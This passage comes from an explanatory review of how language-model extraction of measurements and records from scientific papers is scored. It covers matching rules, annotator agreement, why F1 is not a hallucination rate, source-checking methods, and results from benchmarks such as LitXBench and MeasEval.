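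Even the false positives on empty fields only approximate fabrication, because the model may have taken a real value from another material in the paper. For the enzyme-like materials, the prompt also requires a 1 or a 0 for each of 11 chemical elements, while the gold field stays empty if the paper does not settle whether the element is present. In those cases, a model that follows the prompt gets a false positive whichever number it gives. The count also misses some fabrications. An invented band gap of 3.3 eV would be scored as a wrong value because the gold field is not empty. Estimating fabrication from these rules would require counting false positives on empty fields separately, leaving out the fields that force an answer, and checking the rest against the paper.

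Whole papers also make pairing harder, since the scorer has to match materials as well as values. He and colleagues match records by an identifier or an unambiguous name, which they can do because they tell the model in advance which materials to look for. They rule out pairing records by similarity of value. With the films, a scorer that paired by value could match the returned annealed films at 3.4 eV with the gold untreated films at 3.4 eV and mark the band gap as correct. MeasEval pairs by value but then checks the entity, so the swap shows up in the entity check instead.

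*LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026), a benchmark of 19 alloy papers, requires the model to find the materials itself. The scorer pairs the model's materials with the gold ones using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the best total match. Measurements make up half the overall score, processing steps a fifth, and the sets of materials and of microstructures the rest. Two measurements must be of the same kind to match. The scorer then compares their values and units, followed by temperature, pressure and any sign such as "≤".

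Chong and Colindres write that the measurement score compares measurements "regardless of which material they are for". If this is literally true, swapping the two band gaps would not lower the score. The swap would also leave the processing steps and the number of materials unchanged. That would be a serious weakness in a benchmark meant to test whether models link measurements to the right samples. But they also describe pairing the materials before computing F1, so the scorer may be stricter than this wording suggests.

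### Matching after normalisation

Many scorers convert units and standardise names before comparing an extraction with its gold annotation, so that differences in notation do not count as errors.

For numbers, the main decision is how much difference from the gold value to allow. *Material Database Agent* converts units and then compares most settings directly, but allows a relative difference of 1% for energy density and for the ratio of depth to width. If a model returned the annealing temperature as 723 K and the converted gold value was 723.15 K, a direct comparison would reject it, while a 1% tolerance would accept it. For temperatures, the tolerance also depends on the unit used for the comparison, since 1% of this temperature is about 7 degrees in kelvin but only 4.5 in Celsius.

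Material names are harder to score because similar spelling is a poor test of a match. Foppiano, Lambard and colleagues (2024), in *Mining experimental data from Materials Science literature with Large Language Models*, point out that "solar cell" and "solar cells" mean the same thing, while "Ca" and "Cr" differ by one letter and are different elements. They use formula matching instead, but only when the returned name and the gold name are not identical. A parser converts each name into a chemical formula and then into a list of elements with their amounts. The names match if the lists agree element by element.

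Foppiano and colleagues tried this on the superconducting materials that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had extracted from papers. The output stayed the same and only the matching rule changed:

| | Identical strings only | With formula matching |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 22.5% | 61.1% |
| Recall | 13.6% | 36.0% |
| F1 | 17.0% | 45.3% |

Formula matching added 176 matches to the original 107, so well over half of this model's matches depended on the matching rule. Foppiano and colleagues checked the added matches by hand and found five that were wrong, all because the parser had misread a formula. They give the number of expected materials as 1,402, but the number calculated from the recall figures is about 785.

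The higher score is appropriate for some uses of the records but not others. In most of the new matches, the model had left out a detail next to the formula. For example, "hole-doped La2-xSrxCuO4" now matched the same formula without "hole-doped". In another accepted match, one side described samples of Eu1-xKxFe2As2 with x = 0.35, 0.45 and 0.5, and the other had only Eu0.5K0.5Fe2As2, the last of the three. Such matches are good enough for a list of the compounds a paper discusses, but not for a database of measurements, because the temperature at which such a material becomes superconducting changes with its composition. The 45% is a better estimate of how often the model found the right compound, but a poor measure of how often it identified the right sample.

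Normalisation can also turn a correct extraction into an error. Chong and Colindres tested a pipeline that extracted a light alloy's yield strength (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) and labelled it "Yield Strength". The value came from a compression test, but a second model that later standardised the labels changed this one to yield strength under tension, which made the record wrong even though the value was correct. Chong and Colindres recommend having the model choose from a fixed list of property names during extraction, when its input still includes the paper's description of the test.

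## Limits of gold annotations, and checking values against the source text

All of these scoring methods treat the gold annotation as correct, although annotators often disagree about entities, properties and qualifiers. A model can therefore lose points for an answer that a second annotator would have given.

### How far annotators agree

Both MeasEval and its main successor report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the amount that chance alone would produce:

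α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most words in a paragraph belong to no span, so two people marking words at random would still agree on many of them.

Suppose one annotator marks "Films" as the entity for 3.2 eV in the running example, and another marks "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h". Comparing their labels word by word gives:

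- **Observed disagreement:** they differ on 7 of the sentence's 21 words, which is 0.333.
- **Expected disagreement:** of their 42 labels, 9 are "entity" and 33 are "not entity". Two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 9 × 33 ÷ (42 × 41) ≈ 0.345.
- **Alpha:** 1 − 0.333 ÷ 0.345 ≈ 0.03.

Alpha is almost zero even though both annotators mean the same films. The example is extreme because the longer span covers a third of a short sentence, but it shows that a low alpha can come from disagreement about where a span ends as well as about what a number measures.

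Harper and colleagues calculated alpha on a subset of the training data containing 248 quantities. Huang and colleagues did the same for MeasEval-Ext, a test set that they built from newer papers:

| Part | MeasEval | MeasEval-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.943 | 0.921 |
| Unit | 0.866 | not reported |
| Measured property | 0.641 | 0.584 |
| Measured entity | 0.546 | 0.639 |
| Qualifier | 0.334 | 0.416 |

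MeasEval-Ext has 135 passages, the same number as MeasEval's test set. Huang and colleagues chose passages with units and complex expressions that do not occur in the training data, so that a model could not rely on having seen them. This makes the set a useful test of unfamiliar notation, but error rates on it may not carry over to ordinary recent papers. Two researchers from the team's laboratory labelled each passage independently, following MeasEval's guidelines, and then settled their differences in a meeting. Because they work in the same laboratory, they may share habits that raise their agreement.

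In both datasets, annotators agree almost completely on quantities but poorly on qualifiers. Neither dataset has an agreement figure for relations, so it is unclear how often two annotators would link the same value to the same sample.

Annotators can agree more closely when the task is narrower. Saier and colleagues had two people mark hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose for a machine learning method, in 20 passages. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.867 for the entities and 0.737 for the relations. A program had selected the passages as likely to report such settings, and sentences like "we set the learning rate to 0.001" probably leave less room for interpretation than most measurements.

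Different datasets can follow different rules even for bare numbers, regardless of the agreement within each dataset. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025) notes that some earlier datasets ignore signs or split a fraction into several numbers. A model that correctly returned "−4 °C" could fail to match an annotation that omits the minus sign.

### What a mismatch shows

If a model returns a quantity that is not in the gold annotation, there is probably an error, because two people would nearly always agree on the quantities. A mismatched qualifier is much weaker evidence of hallucination. The model may have invented a condition, or it may have chosen a different phrase from the same sentence, as people often do.

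Harper and colleagues suggest that different readings of a measurement's context "are not automatically right or wrong", and that different uses may call for different readings. They offer this as a hypothesis, based on the low agreement, their annotation guidelines, and the several interpretations of one quantity that some systems returned. They leave sorting the disagreements to others.

The hypothesis is plausible for the films. Someone compiling a list of materials would want "Films" as the entity, with the annealing in a separate field, while someone comparing samples might prefer "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h". But no use of the data would justify giving the annealed films a band gap of 3.4 eV. An evaluation that allows several readings should therefore accept any that the text supports, but not everything an annotator might have written.

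Some disagreements are mistakes, and a few seem to remain in the gold annotation. The *multidomain measextract corpus*, a dataset that reprints MeasEval's paragraphs and labels in a simpler format, includes a passage about the CES-D, a depression questionnaire. Researchers had tested the questionnaire using a structured psychiatric interview as the standard of comparison, and found a sensitivity of 89%. The annotation gives the interview as the measured entity, although the 89% describes the questionnaire. In a similar passage about another questionnaire, the annotation correctly names the questionnaire. A model that extracted the correct entity from both passages would be marked wrong on the first.

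Another passage in the corpus reports an odds ratio of 2.30 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03–5.13, but the only quantity in its annotation is the 95%. Unless the conversion to the simpler format lost some records, a model that returned 2.30 would get a false positive, just as if it had made the number up. Both passages are from the training data, so they did not directly affect test scores, but the same procedure produced the test set.

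Counts are also annotated inconsistently. The annotation for "5318 participants" includes the noun in the quantity and gives "participants" as the unit. For "20 civil service departments", the quantity is only "20", the unit is empty and the departments are the entity. Either choice is reasonable, but a model that always made the same one would sometimes be marked wrong.

Harper and colleagues released the annotators' original labels for the 248 quantities, partly so that others could compare systems with people. Running the scorer on each annotator's labels would show what score a careful person gets. That score would be somewhat generous, since the gold annotation was made from those same labels, but it would still help interpret a model's 0.15 on qualifiers. Having annotators relabel some paragraphs after a few months would also help explain why they disagree. If they repeated their own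 choices but still differed from each other, each would probably be interpreting the text consistently but in a different way. If they contradicted their earlier labels, the problem would more likely be the text or the guidelines.

### The Rhea example

Huang and colleagues print two answers for a passage about Rhea, a moon of Saturn. The passage justifies a simplification in a simulation of electrons near Rhea on the grounds that the electrons' gyroradius, the radius of the circles they trace around magnetic field lines, is much smaller than the moon's diameter. It gives the gyroradius in parentheses as "15–35 km for electrons between 20 and 100 keV".

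One answer came from rule-based prompting, in which the model works through the full annotation rules, and the other from sentence-based prompting, in which it first finds the sentence that holds the quantity:

| | Entity for 15–35 km | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | electrons | gyroradius |
| Sentence-based | Rhea's diameter | none |

The rule-based answer is right about what the range describes. The parenthesis comes directly after "Rhea's diameter", which may explain the other answer, but a moon's diameter would not depend on the energy of nearby electrons. The range is also far from Rhea's actual diameter of about 1,500 km. *Cassini imaging search rules out rings around Rhea* (Tiscareno, Burns and colleagues, 2010) gives the moon's radius as 764 km.

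The sentence-based answer is therefore a misattribution by the standard of faithfulness to the paper. This is a surprising choice of example because Huang and colleagues recommend sentence-based prompting. One example cannot establish which method is better overall, but it does show that finding the right sentence does not guarantee extracting the right length when the sentence contains two.

The figure omits the gold annotation, so readers cannot tell which answer would have scored higher. The scorer would penalise the sentence-based answer if the annotators made electrons the entity, but it would penalise the correct answer if they linked the range to the nearest noun phrase. Checking both answers against the passage avoids this uncertainty.

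The rule-based answer is also flawed, because it records 15–35 km as having no qualifier, although the gyroradius has that range only for electrons between 20 and 100 keV. Both answers record the energy as a separate quantity that describes electrons, so a database would hold the two facts with no link between them. Someone looking up the gyroradius of electrons at another energy could easily use the 15–35 km range by mistake.

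### Why F1 is not a hallucination rate

Even with a perfect gold annotation, F1 would not be a hallucination rate, because it combines inventions, misreadings, boundary errors and omissions. The faulty output for the films sentence had a quantity F1 of 0.75, with one invented value and one missing. Suppose another model invented nothing and returned all four quantities, but wrote "band gap of 3.2 eV" for one of them. Exact matching would count that overlong span as one false positive and one false negative, and F1 would again be 0.75.

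Two systems with the same F1 can also return very different numbers of wrong items. Huang and colleagues tested their trained model on ChEMU, a set of chemical patents annotated with items such as reaction products, temperatures and yields. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, which they gave prompts written for chemistry. The last three rows follow from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report:

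| | MeasHalu | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Correct items per 100 in gold | 68 | 78 |
| Wrong items returned | 12 | 30 |
| Gold items missed | 32 | 22 |

DeepSeek-R1 returned about two and a half times as many wrong items as MeasHalu, although their F1 scores differ by less than 0.01. MeasHalu would be the better choice for a database that nobody will check by hand. DeepSeek-R1 might be better if a person will review every record, because deleting a wrong record is usually easier than finding a missing one.

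Precision is closer to what a database user needs to know, but it is not a hallucination rate either. Huang and colleagues take their model's high precision as a sign that it suppresses hallucinated predictions. Yet DeepSeek-R1's precision on the same patents fell from 0.72 to 0.55 when the prompt used MeasEval's categories instead of chemical ones. The model probably sorted real values into categories that did not match the annotation's, rather than inventing that many more values.

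The problem is worse for qualifiers and other sparse parts. With partial overlap accepted, precision there was 0.44 for MeasHalu and 0.22 for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, so more than three quarters of what GPT-5 returned did not match the gold annotations. Because annotators agree so little on qualifiers, nobody can tell from this figure how much of the unmatched output was unsupported by the text.

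An experiment by Saier and colleagues shows that F1 can improve even as hallucination increases. They asked several language models to return hyperparameters in either JSON or YAML, a similar format with less punctuation. With YAML, every model had a higher F1 for entities, but overall the models returned slightly more entities that were not in the text. For one model, Falcon, F1 rose from 10.2% to 19.8% even though precision fell from 37.1% to 32.7%, because the model found many more of the real entities.

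Huang and colleagues write that their method "substantially reduces hallucination rates", but the extraction results they report are scores for matching the gold annotation. They do not count how often each of their five classes of hallucination occurred. Higher scores are consistent with fewer hallucinations, but they could also come from better span boundaries or fewer omissions. To find out, someone would have to sort a sample of the wrong items from before and after training by type.

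### Checking a record against the source

Several checks need only the paper and the extracted record, so they also work on papers that nobody has annotated. The table applies three of them to the faulty output for the films sentence:

| Record | Value is in the source | Unit fits the property | Sentence supports the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 °C, films, annealed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4 eV, annealed films, band gap | Yes | Yes | No |
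| 3.2 eV, untreated films, band gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| 300 K, films, no property | No | Cannot tell | No |

A program can check, with very little computation, whether each returned value appears in the source text, but here it would catch only one of the three wrong records, the one with 300 K.

The search can also flag correct values. In the study by Saier and colleagues, for example, the model wrote "λ" in place of typesetting code, and telling it to copy the strings exactly did not solve the problem. The same number can also be written as 0.001, 1e-3 or 1 × 10⁻³. A program should therefore convert the extracted value and the source text to a common form before comparing them.

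Looser matching risks accepting invented values, because short numbers appear almost anywhere. A text search for "2" in the films sentence would match both "2 h" and "3.2 eV". In a whole paper, an invented value of 2 or 10 would nearly always match something, perhaps a page number. Requiring the unit next to the number removes many of these false matches but would miss the first two values in "200, 300 or 400 ml".

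To find omissions, a program can run the search in reverse, listing every quantity in the text and looking for each one in the output's quantity fields. For the films, this would reveal the missing "2 h", as long as the program ignored the qualifier field, where those characters appear.

Saier and colleagues also observed fewer hallucinated entities when they forced the output to follow a grammar, a formal description of the permitted format. The grammar prevented every formatting error, but it probably contributed little to the drop in hallucinations because it controls only the format. In the same run, they also gave the model five worked examples, which can show a model what to leave out, and used a newer version that accepts longer input.

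**Is the value possible?** A program with a list of properties and their permitted units can reject a band gap in metres without checking the paper. This would catch some misattributions, for example if a model gave 450 °C as the band gap. It would not catch the swap, where both values are in eV, or the Rhea error, because a diameter can be in kilometres. A plausible range for each property would catch the Rhea error only if someone had supplied the moon's approximate size. Ranges also flag unusual results that a database should keep, so a value outside the range is a reason to read the paper rather than to delete the record.

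Huang and colleagues use an even weaker test during training. Their formula applies the fabrication penalty when two programs that recognise quantities cannot read the returned string as a quantity. It would penalise "high temperature" in the quantity field but not an invented "300 K", because "300 K" is a valid quantity.

Some systems return the sentence that each value came from. Huang and colleagues reward their model for returning sentences that a program can find in the source, which discourages invented quotations. But a real sentence can still contradict the record. For example, the films sentence is a real source for both band gaps, and the Rhea passage does contain "15–35 km" and "Rhea's diameter".

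Testing for support means turning the record into a claim, such as "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h had a band gap of 3.4 eV", and judging whether the passage supports it. Only this check finds the swap. A person can do it reliably but slowly. A second language model is faster, but the model in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* missed all 40 cells with misplaced data when checking a whole table. Checking one claim against one sentence at a time should be easier.

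Confidence scores can help decide which records a person should read first. A program might repeat the extraction several times and see whether the answers agree, or check whether the fields of a record are consistent. Neither method is certain to find the swap, since a model may misread a sentence the same way every time.

The model's token probabilities are another possible signal. Huang and colleagues measured their entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Before the final stage of training, 13% of the spans for entities, properties and qualifiers contained a high-entropy token, compared with 0.16% of the spans for quantities, units and modifiers. High entropy was thus more common in the parts on which people also disagree. One high-entropy token was the start of "furnace", the wrong entity in the annealing example,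 so a reviewer who looked at high-entropy records first would have found that error.

After the final stage, the share for entities, properties and qualifiers fell to 5%. Lower entropy only means that the model has become more certain, although Huang and colleagues describe the change as convergence "toward deterministic facts". They do not report whether its uncertain answers were wrong more often than its certain ones, which a reviewer would need to know before relying on such a score. Some of the uncertainty was also only about how to write the answer. In the furnace example, the model split the probability for the correct entity between "Samples", "samples" and a version with a stray quotation mark.

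## How often current models fail, and on which extractions

Published accuracy for language models that extract data from papers ranges from about 20% to about 95%, and seems to depend more on the task than on the model. Chong and Colindres measured an F1 of 0.73 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the alloy papers in their benchmark, LitXBench. When GPT-5.2 processed the same papers as part of KnowMat2, an existing extraction pipeline, F1 was 0.43. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 on extracting statistical results from papers in five other fields, and its F1 averaged 0.28. By comparison, F1 differed by 0.15 between the best and worst of the nine set-ups that Chong and Colindres prompted directly.

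The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, so the newest models probably fail less often than the figures here suggest.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the model's input and the requested output in each study. All three studies are from 2026, and *From Papers to Property Tables* is from April.

| Study | Model | Input | Required output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
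| *From Papers to Property Tables* | Gemini 3 Pro | One paper, including figures | 37 fields per experiment | 94.7% of fields correct |
| Chong and Colindres | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Text and tables of one paper | Every hardness value | F1 0.95 |
| Chong and Colindres | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in a coding tool | Text and tables of one paper | Every material, with its processing, structure and measurements | F1 0.80 |
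| Tan and D’Souza | GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL | One paper, or about ten at once | The country of the study | F1 0.72 |
| Tan and D’Souza | GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL | One paper, or about ten at once | Two variables and the statistical method that links them | F1 0.21 |

Unlike F1, the 94.7% accuracy includes fields that the model correctly leaves blank. Suppose a paper reports 20 of the 37 fields, and a model fills in those 20, gets 17 right and leaves the 17 unreported fields blank. Its accuracy is 92% (34 of 37), but its precision and recall are both 85% (17 of 20).

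The number of fields in a record matters even more. If a model gets each field right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five fields of a record right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real errors tend to occur together, so the drop is usually smaller, but whole-record scores will still be well below single-field scores.

Strict matching lowers scores further. Sundaram and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 read tables from papers on polymer nanocomposites. Its F1 was 0.86 for property names, but only 0.42 when the value, unit and condition all had to match exactly. Conditions are hard to extract even when scoring gives partial credit, as GPT-5's low precision on qualifiers showed.

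Sundaram and colleagues put the precision and recall of the best LLM pipelines in materials science between the high 80s and the mid-90s percent. That range is reasonable to expect for a narrow request, such as extracting every hardness value in a paper, but too optimistic for extracting complete records of experiments.

### Values from text, calculations and figures

The 30 articles in *From Papers to Property Tables* are about spall strength, the tension at which a metal tears apart internally after a shock. In a typical experiment, called a shot, researchers fire a thin plate at a metal sample. Gemini 3 Pro had to fill in 37 fields for each shot, including the impact velocity, the grain size and the peak stress.

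The prompt told the model which sources to try, and in what order. It had to look for each value in the text and tables, and calculate the value from other reported quantities if it wasn't there. The model could read a value off a figure only if both of these approaches failed. It also recorded which source it had used, so the study could score each one separately:

| Source | Values checked | Correct |
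|---|---|---|
| Text and tables | 9,835 | 94.9% |
| Calculation | 1,918 | 92.0% |
| Figures | 214 | 83.5% |
| All | 11,967 | 94.7% |

The figure count is the total minus the other two. (The three rows imply an overall accuracy of about 94.3%, slightly below the published value.)

Fewer than 2% of the values came from figures, so the overall accuracy barely reflects how well the model reads figures. Three articles scored below 90%, mainly because much of their data was in figures. But about 500 of the roughly 690 errors were in values from text and tables, because most of the values came from there.

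Most of the errors were minor, according to the study, but some were large. In one figure, small print led the model to read an axis multiplier as 10⁵ instead of 10⁶, which made the strain rates ten times too low. In another, two circles overlapped and the model assigned a spall strength to the wrong shot.

Calculated values can also be wrong because the model misread an input. For one aluminium alloy, the model took a velocity of 48 m/s from a graph, although the paper's table gave 54 m/s. It then used the wrong velocity in a correct formula, and the resulting stress was about 10% too low.

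The 94.7% accuracy may be somewhat inflated. The 37 fields include the paper's title and DOI, which are easy to copy and are the same for every shot. The researchers also revised the prompt several times after seeing errors in the output. If they used these 30 articles for those revisions, accuracy on new papers will probably be lower. It is also unclear how strictly they scored numbers. The stated tolerance was 0.5%, but the study describes 590 m/s as acceptable for 594 m/s, a difference of 0.67%.

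The researchers gave the same prompt and articles to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. It agreed with Gemini on 89% of the values from text and tables, but on only 48% of those from figures. Claude could be right only where it agreed with Gemini (48% of the figure values) or where Gemini was wrong (another 16.5%). Claude was therefore right on at most about 64% of the figure values, assuming that both comparisons covered the same values. Gemini's 83.5% accuracy on figures is evidently not typical of models from that time.

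### Complete experiments from alloy papers

LitXBench contains 1,426 measurements of 101 materials. Chong and Colindres removed the figures and asked each model to return every material in a paper, along with how the researchers made it, its microstructure (the arrangement of grains and phases inside it) and all its measurements. Some of the F1 scores were:

| Model | Overall | Materials | Processing | Measurements | Microstructure |
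|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Gemini CLI | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| KnowMat2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Gemini CLI and Claude Code are coding tools, so they suit this benchmark, which stores its records as program code. The materials score is high partly because it mainly tests whether the model returned the right number of materials. The measurements score matters most for a database of properties, and the best model reached only 0.74 on it.

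Models did much better when they extracted only one property. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an F1 between 0.88 and 0.95 on each of five mechanical properties. For tensile strength, it found every value in the benchmark, but about one in six of the values it returned was wrong.

Chong and Colindres also tested how well models can sort values that they don't have to find. They gave each model a paper and all the correct measurements and processing steps in random order, and asked it to group them by material. The results suggest that strong and weak models fail for different reasons:

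| Model | Finding and sorting | Sorting only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Gemini's F1 was 0.23 short of a perfect score on the full task and 0.08 short when it only had to sort values by material, so most of its errors seem to come from finding and labelling the values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was 0.35 short on the full task and 0.25 short on sorting alone, so its main problem was probably linking values to materials. These scores may understate linking errors if the scorer ignores which material each measurement belongs to.

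### Errors in the reference values

Some of the apparent errors in any such test are mistakes in the reference data. Chong and Colindres argue that researchers should not trust values extracted by hand unless someone can audit them. Part of their evidence is their own benchmark, for which one person extracted the values from all 19 papers. Claude and Gemini models then found dozens of mistakes that the team had missed despite reading every paper several times. People reviewed each proposed correction before accepting it. After a few more errors turned up during the experiments, the team rescored all the models.

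LitXBench shares 18 papers with MPEA, an older dataset of alloy properties that people compiled from papers. Only 87.4% of the measured values from those 18 papers matched, even in a lenient comparison that ignored what kind of measurement each number was.

Either dataset could be wrong in a mismatch, but LitXBench has been checked much more. If most of the mismatches are errors in MPEA, a model that extracted everything correctly would score only about 87% against it. So a model that scores in the high 80s against an unaudited dataset could be nearly perfect, or it could be making many errors of its own.

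Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are among the top scorers on LitXBench, but both also helped to correct it. Where a paper is ambiguous, the corrections may favour these models' interpretations, which would inflate their scores. Human review reduces this risk, but reviewers may well accept a plausible suggestion.

### Statistical results for meta-analysis

A meta-analysis needs records with many linked parts. For a study of compassion and burnout, for example, a record might include the two variables, the statistical method, the effect size (how strongly the variables are related) and any condition on the result. Tan and D’Souza tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 52 papers from medicine, social science, agriculture, environmental science and civil engineering. They started by asking for single facts and then added parts to the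 record. The scores below are averages over both models, with papers supplied either one at a time or together:

| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Variables | 0.44 |
| Study population | 0.35 |
| Independent and dependent variable, as a pair | 0.26 |
| The pair and the statistical method | 0.21 |
| The pair, method, condition and effect size | 0.00 |

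The independent variable is the one researchers treat as the predictor, and the dependent variable is the outcome. A record counted as correct only if every part matched the gold annotation and came from the right paper.

The F1 of zero in the last row is doubtful, although extracting the full record is clearly the hardest task. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and D’Souza report an average recall on this task of 0.45 for papers with one to five results and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. An F1 of zero means that no record was correct, so the two results can't both be right under the same scoring. The recall figures may come from a looser way of matching.

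Tan and D’Souza conclude that the models mostly recognise the individual parts but fail to link them. Their error counts only partly support this. When the models had to pair variables, 15.5% of the wrong records had the right two variables with their roles swapped. In a partly overlapping set of wrong records, 21.6% had a correct pair attached to the wrong method, effect size or condition. These errors don't account for most of the wrong records. The models also did poorly at listing the variables, which requires no linking, with an F1 of only 0.44. A model that misses a variable, or describes it in words that the scorer rejects, can't get the pair right either.

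Some of the role swaps may also be harmless, because many of the effect sizes in such papers are correlations, which have the same value whichever variable comes first. A swap matters more in a regression, where exchanging the predictor and the outcome generally changes the result.

Another weakness is that one expert produced all of the gold annotation. Tan and D'Souza argue that factual extraction does not require a second annotator, but the dozens of errors in LitXBench make that hard to accept. Tan and D'Souza also report that each field's papers total about 20,000 tokens. With around ten papers per field, that is about 2,000 tokens per paper, far less than a normal article. The figure may be a typo, but if it is correct, the models did not see the full papers.

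Even small extraction errors can make a summary statistic wrong. Tan and D'Souza asked how many studies in each field had a sample size above 100. The answer was right in only 20% of cases, although F1 for the sample sizes themselves was 0.66. The average sample size was wrong in more than 60% of cases, since leaving out one study is enough to change it. But Tan and D'Souza required exact agreement, so even an average that was off by 1% counted as wrong, though it would do little harm in practice.

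Reports on tools for medical reviews are often more optimistic, but the evidence can be thin. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026), which describes a review tool built on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, cites an extraction accuracy of 93.1% for another system, otto-SR, on 12 published reviews. A language model judged whether the answers were correct. The figure also doesn't separate fabrications from omissions.

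Lin and Yeh have no accuracy data for their own tool, but they list typical extraction errors. A model may put a real number from the paper in the wrong place because it reads the wrong table, mistakes a secondary outcome for the main one, or confuses the results for everyone assigned to a treatment with those for the patients who completed it as planned.

### Several samples and scattered evidence

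Many papers report several samples that differ only in how the researchers treated them. In 8 of the 19 LitXBench papers, at least two materials have the same composition. One paper describes two samples of the same five-element alloy that differ only in the pressure used to fuse the powder. A pipeline that identifies materials by composition will merge such samples, as it would the annealed and untreated films in the running example.

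Chong and Colindres blame this kind of grouping for much of KnowMat2's low score. They found the same problem in LeMat-Synth, a pipeline that extracts processing steps. It listed two consecutive annealing steps for a single alloy, at 1,220 °C and 950 °C, that belonged to different samples. With Claude Opus 4.6, LeMat-Synth had an F1 of 0.58 on processing steps, while models told to treat each sample separately scored between 0.82 and 0.88.

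In the spall strength study, Gemini 3 Pro also became less accurate when it had to extract more than about 500 values from one article.

The parts of a record may also be far apart in a paper. Sundaram and colleagues note that the composition may be in the methods section, the property in a table, and the meaning of a symbol only in the caption. In LitXBench, processing steps are easier to extract than measurements, probably because most alloy papers describe the processing in one place.

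Indirect references are even harder. One LitXBench paper describes a type of grain inside one alloy sample and then says the "other two" samples also have it. The authors made four such samples, so a reader has to work out which three they regard as the main ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed this information.

Splitting data across pages does not always cause extraction errors. One article on spall strength lists its shots on one page and their measurements on another. Gemini 3 Pro was prompted to look through the whole document for continued tables, and it matched the two correctly.

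Putting several papers into one prompt can make extraction less accurate, at least for some models. When Tan and D’Souza supplied all the papers in a field together, Qwen3-VL's F1 on records that link variables to units, methods or results fell from 0.22 to 0.05, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.22 to 0.20. On single facts about each study, GPT-5.2's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.66, perhaps because reading the papers separately required an extra step to combine the answers.

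### Empty fields and fields with two possible answers

*From Papers to Property Tables* used a prompt that prohibited inventing data and required a dash for anything missing. One article gave the strain rate for only three of ten shots, and Gemini 3 Pro entered those three and left the other seven blank. But the published accuracy combines correct blanks with correct values, so readers can't tell how often the model filled in a field that should have been empty.

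Information that a paper only implies is a related problem. Sundaram and colleagues point out that authors may call their conditions "standard" or refer to an earlier paper for the procedure. A composition may also be the mixture the researchers intended to make, not the one they later measured. If a model enters the intended composition in a field for measured values, the record is wrong even though the number appears in the paper.

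Sometimes a paper gives two valid values and the template has room for only one. An article on an aluminium alloy reports a lower and an upper velocity for the point at which the metal starts to deform permanently. Gemini 3 Pro returned the lower one and Claude Opus 4.5 the upper one. Both choices are defensible and the fault is in the template, but a scorer would mark one of the models wrong.

### Pairing by order

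When a sentence lists several materials and several values, a model can often match them correctly by pairing the first material with the first value, the second with the second, and so on. This works for "MgB2 and MgB3 showed Tc of 39K and 40K, respectively", an invented sentence from Foppiano and colleagues in which Tc is the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. It fails for this version of the films sentence:

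> Compared with untreated films, annealed films had a smaller band gap, 3.2 eV rather than 3.4 eV.

Here the untreated films come first, but the first value belongs to the annealed films. Pairing films with values in the order they appear would produce the same swap as in the faulty output.

Foppiano and colleagues tested for this habit in a 2024 study of papers on superconductors. They gave OpenAI models a passage along with separate lists of the materials, temperatures and pressures it mentioned, and asked the models to group the items that belonged together. In one version of the test, each list followed the order of the passage. In the other, they shuffled the lists but left the passage unchanged. A model that relied on the passage should do equally well on both. The average F1 scores, in percent, were:

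| Model | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, further trained on lists in the original order | 84.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, further trained on shuffled lists | 85.2 | 85.8 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo without further training lost just under 4 points. Foppiano and colleagues call this a substantial decrease and take it as a sign that the model connected items in sequence. The loss is larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it suggests the model relied on position for only a small share of its answers.

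The version trained on lists in the original order lost 33 points. Pairing by position had worked during training, and the model evidently learned to depend on it. When the test lists were in order, it scored almost the same as the version trained on shuffled lists, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The two trained versions were tested on a smaller set than the untrained models, but a loss of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

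These models date from 2023, and the result does not show how often current models pair by order. Tan and D'Souza report that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL often seemed to assign the roles of predictor and outcome according to which variable the paper mentioned first. They did not run a shuffling test, which would show whether the order of mention caused those errors.

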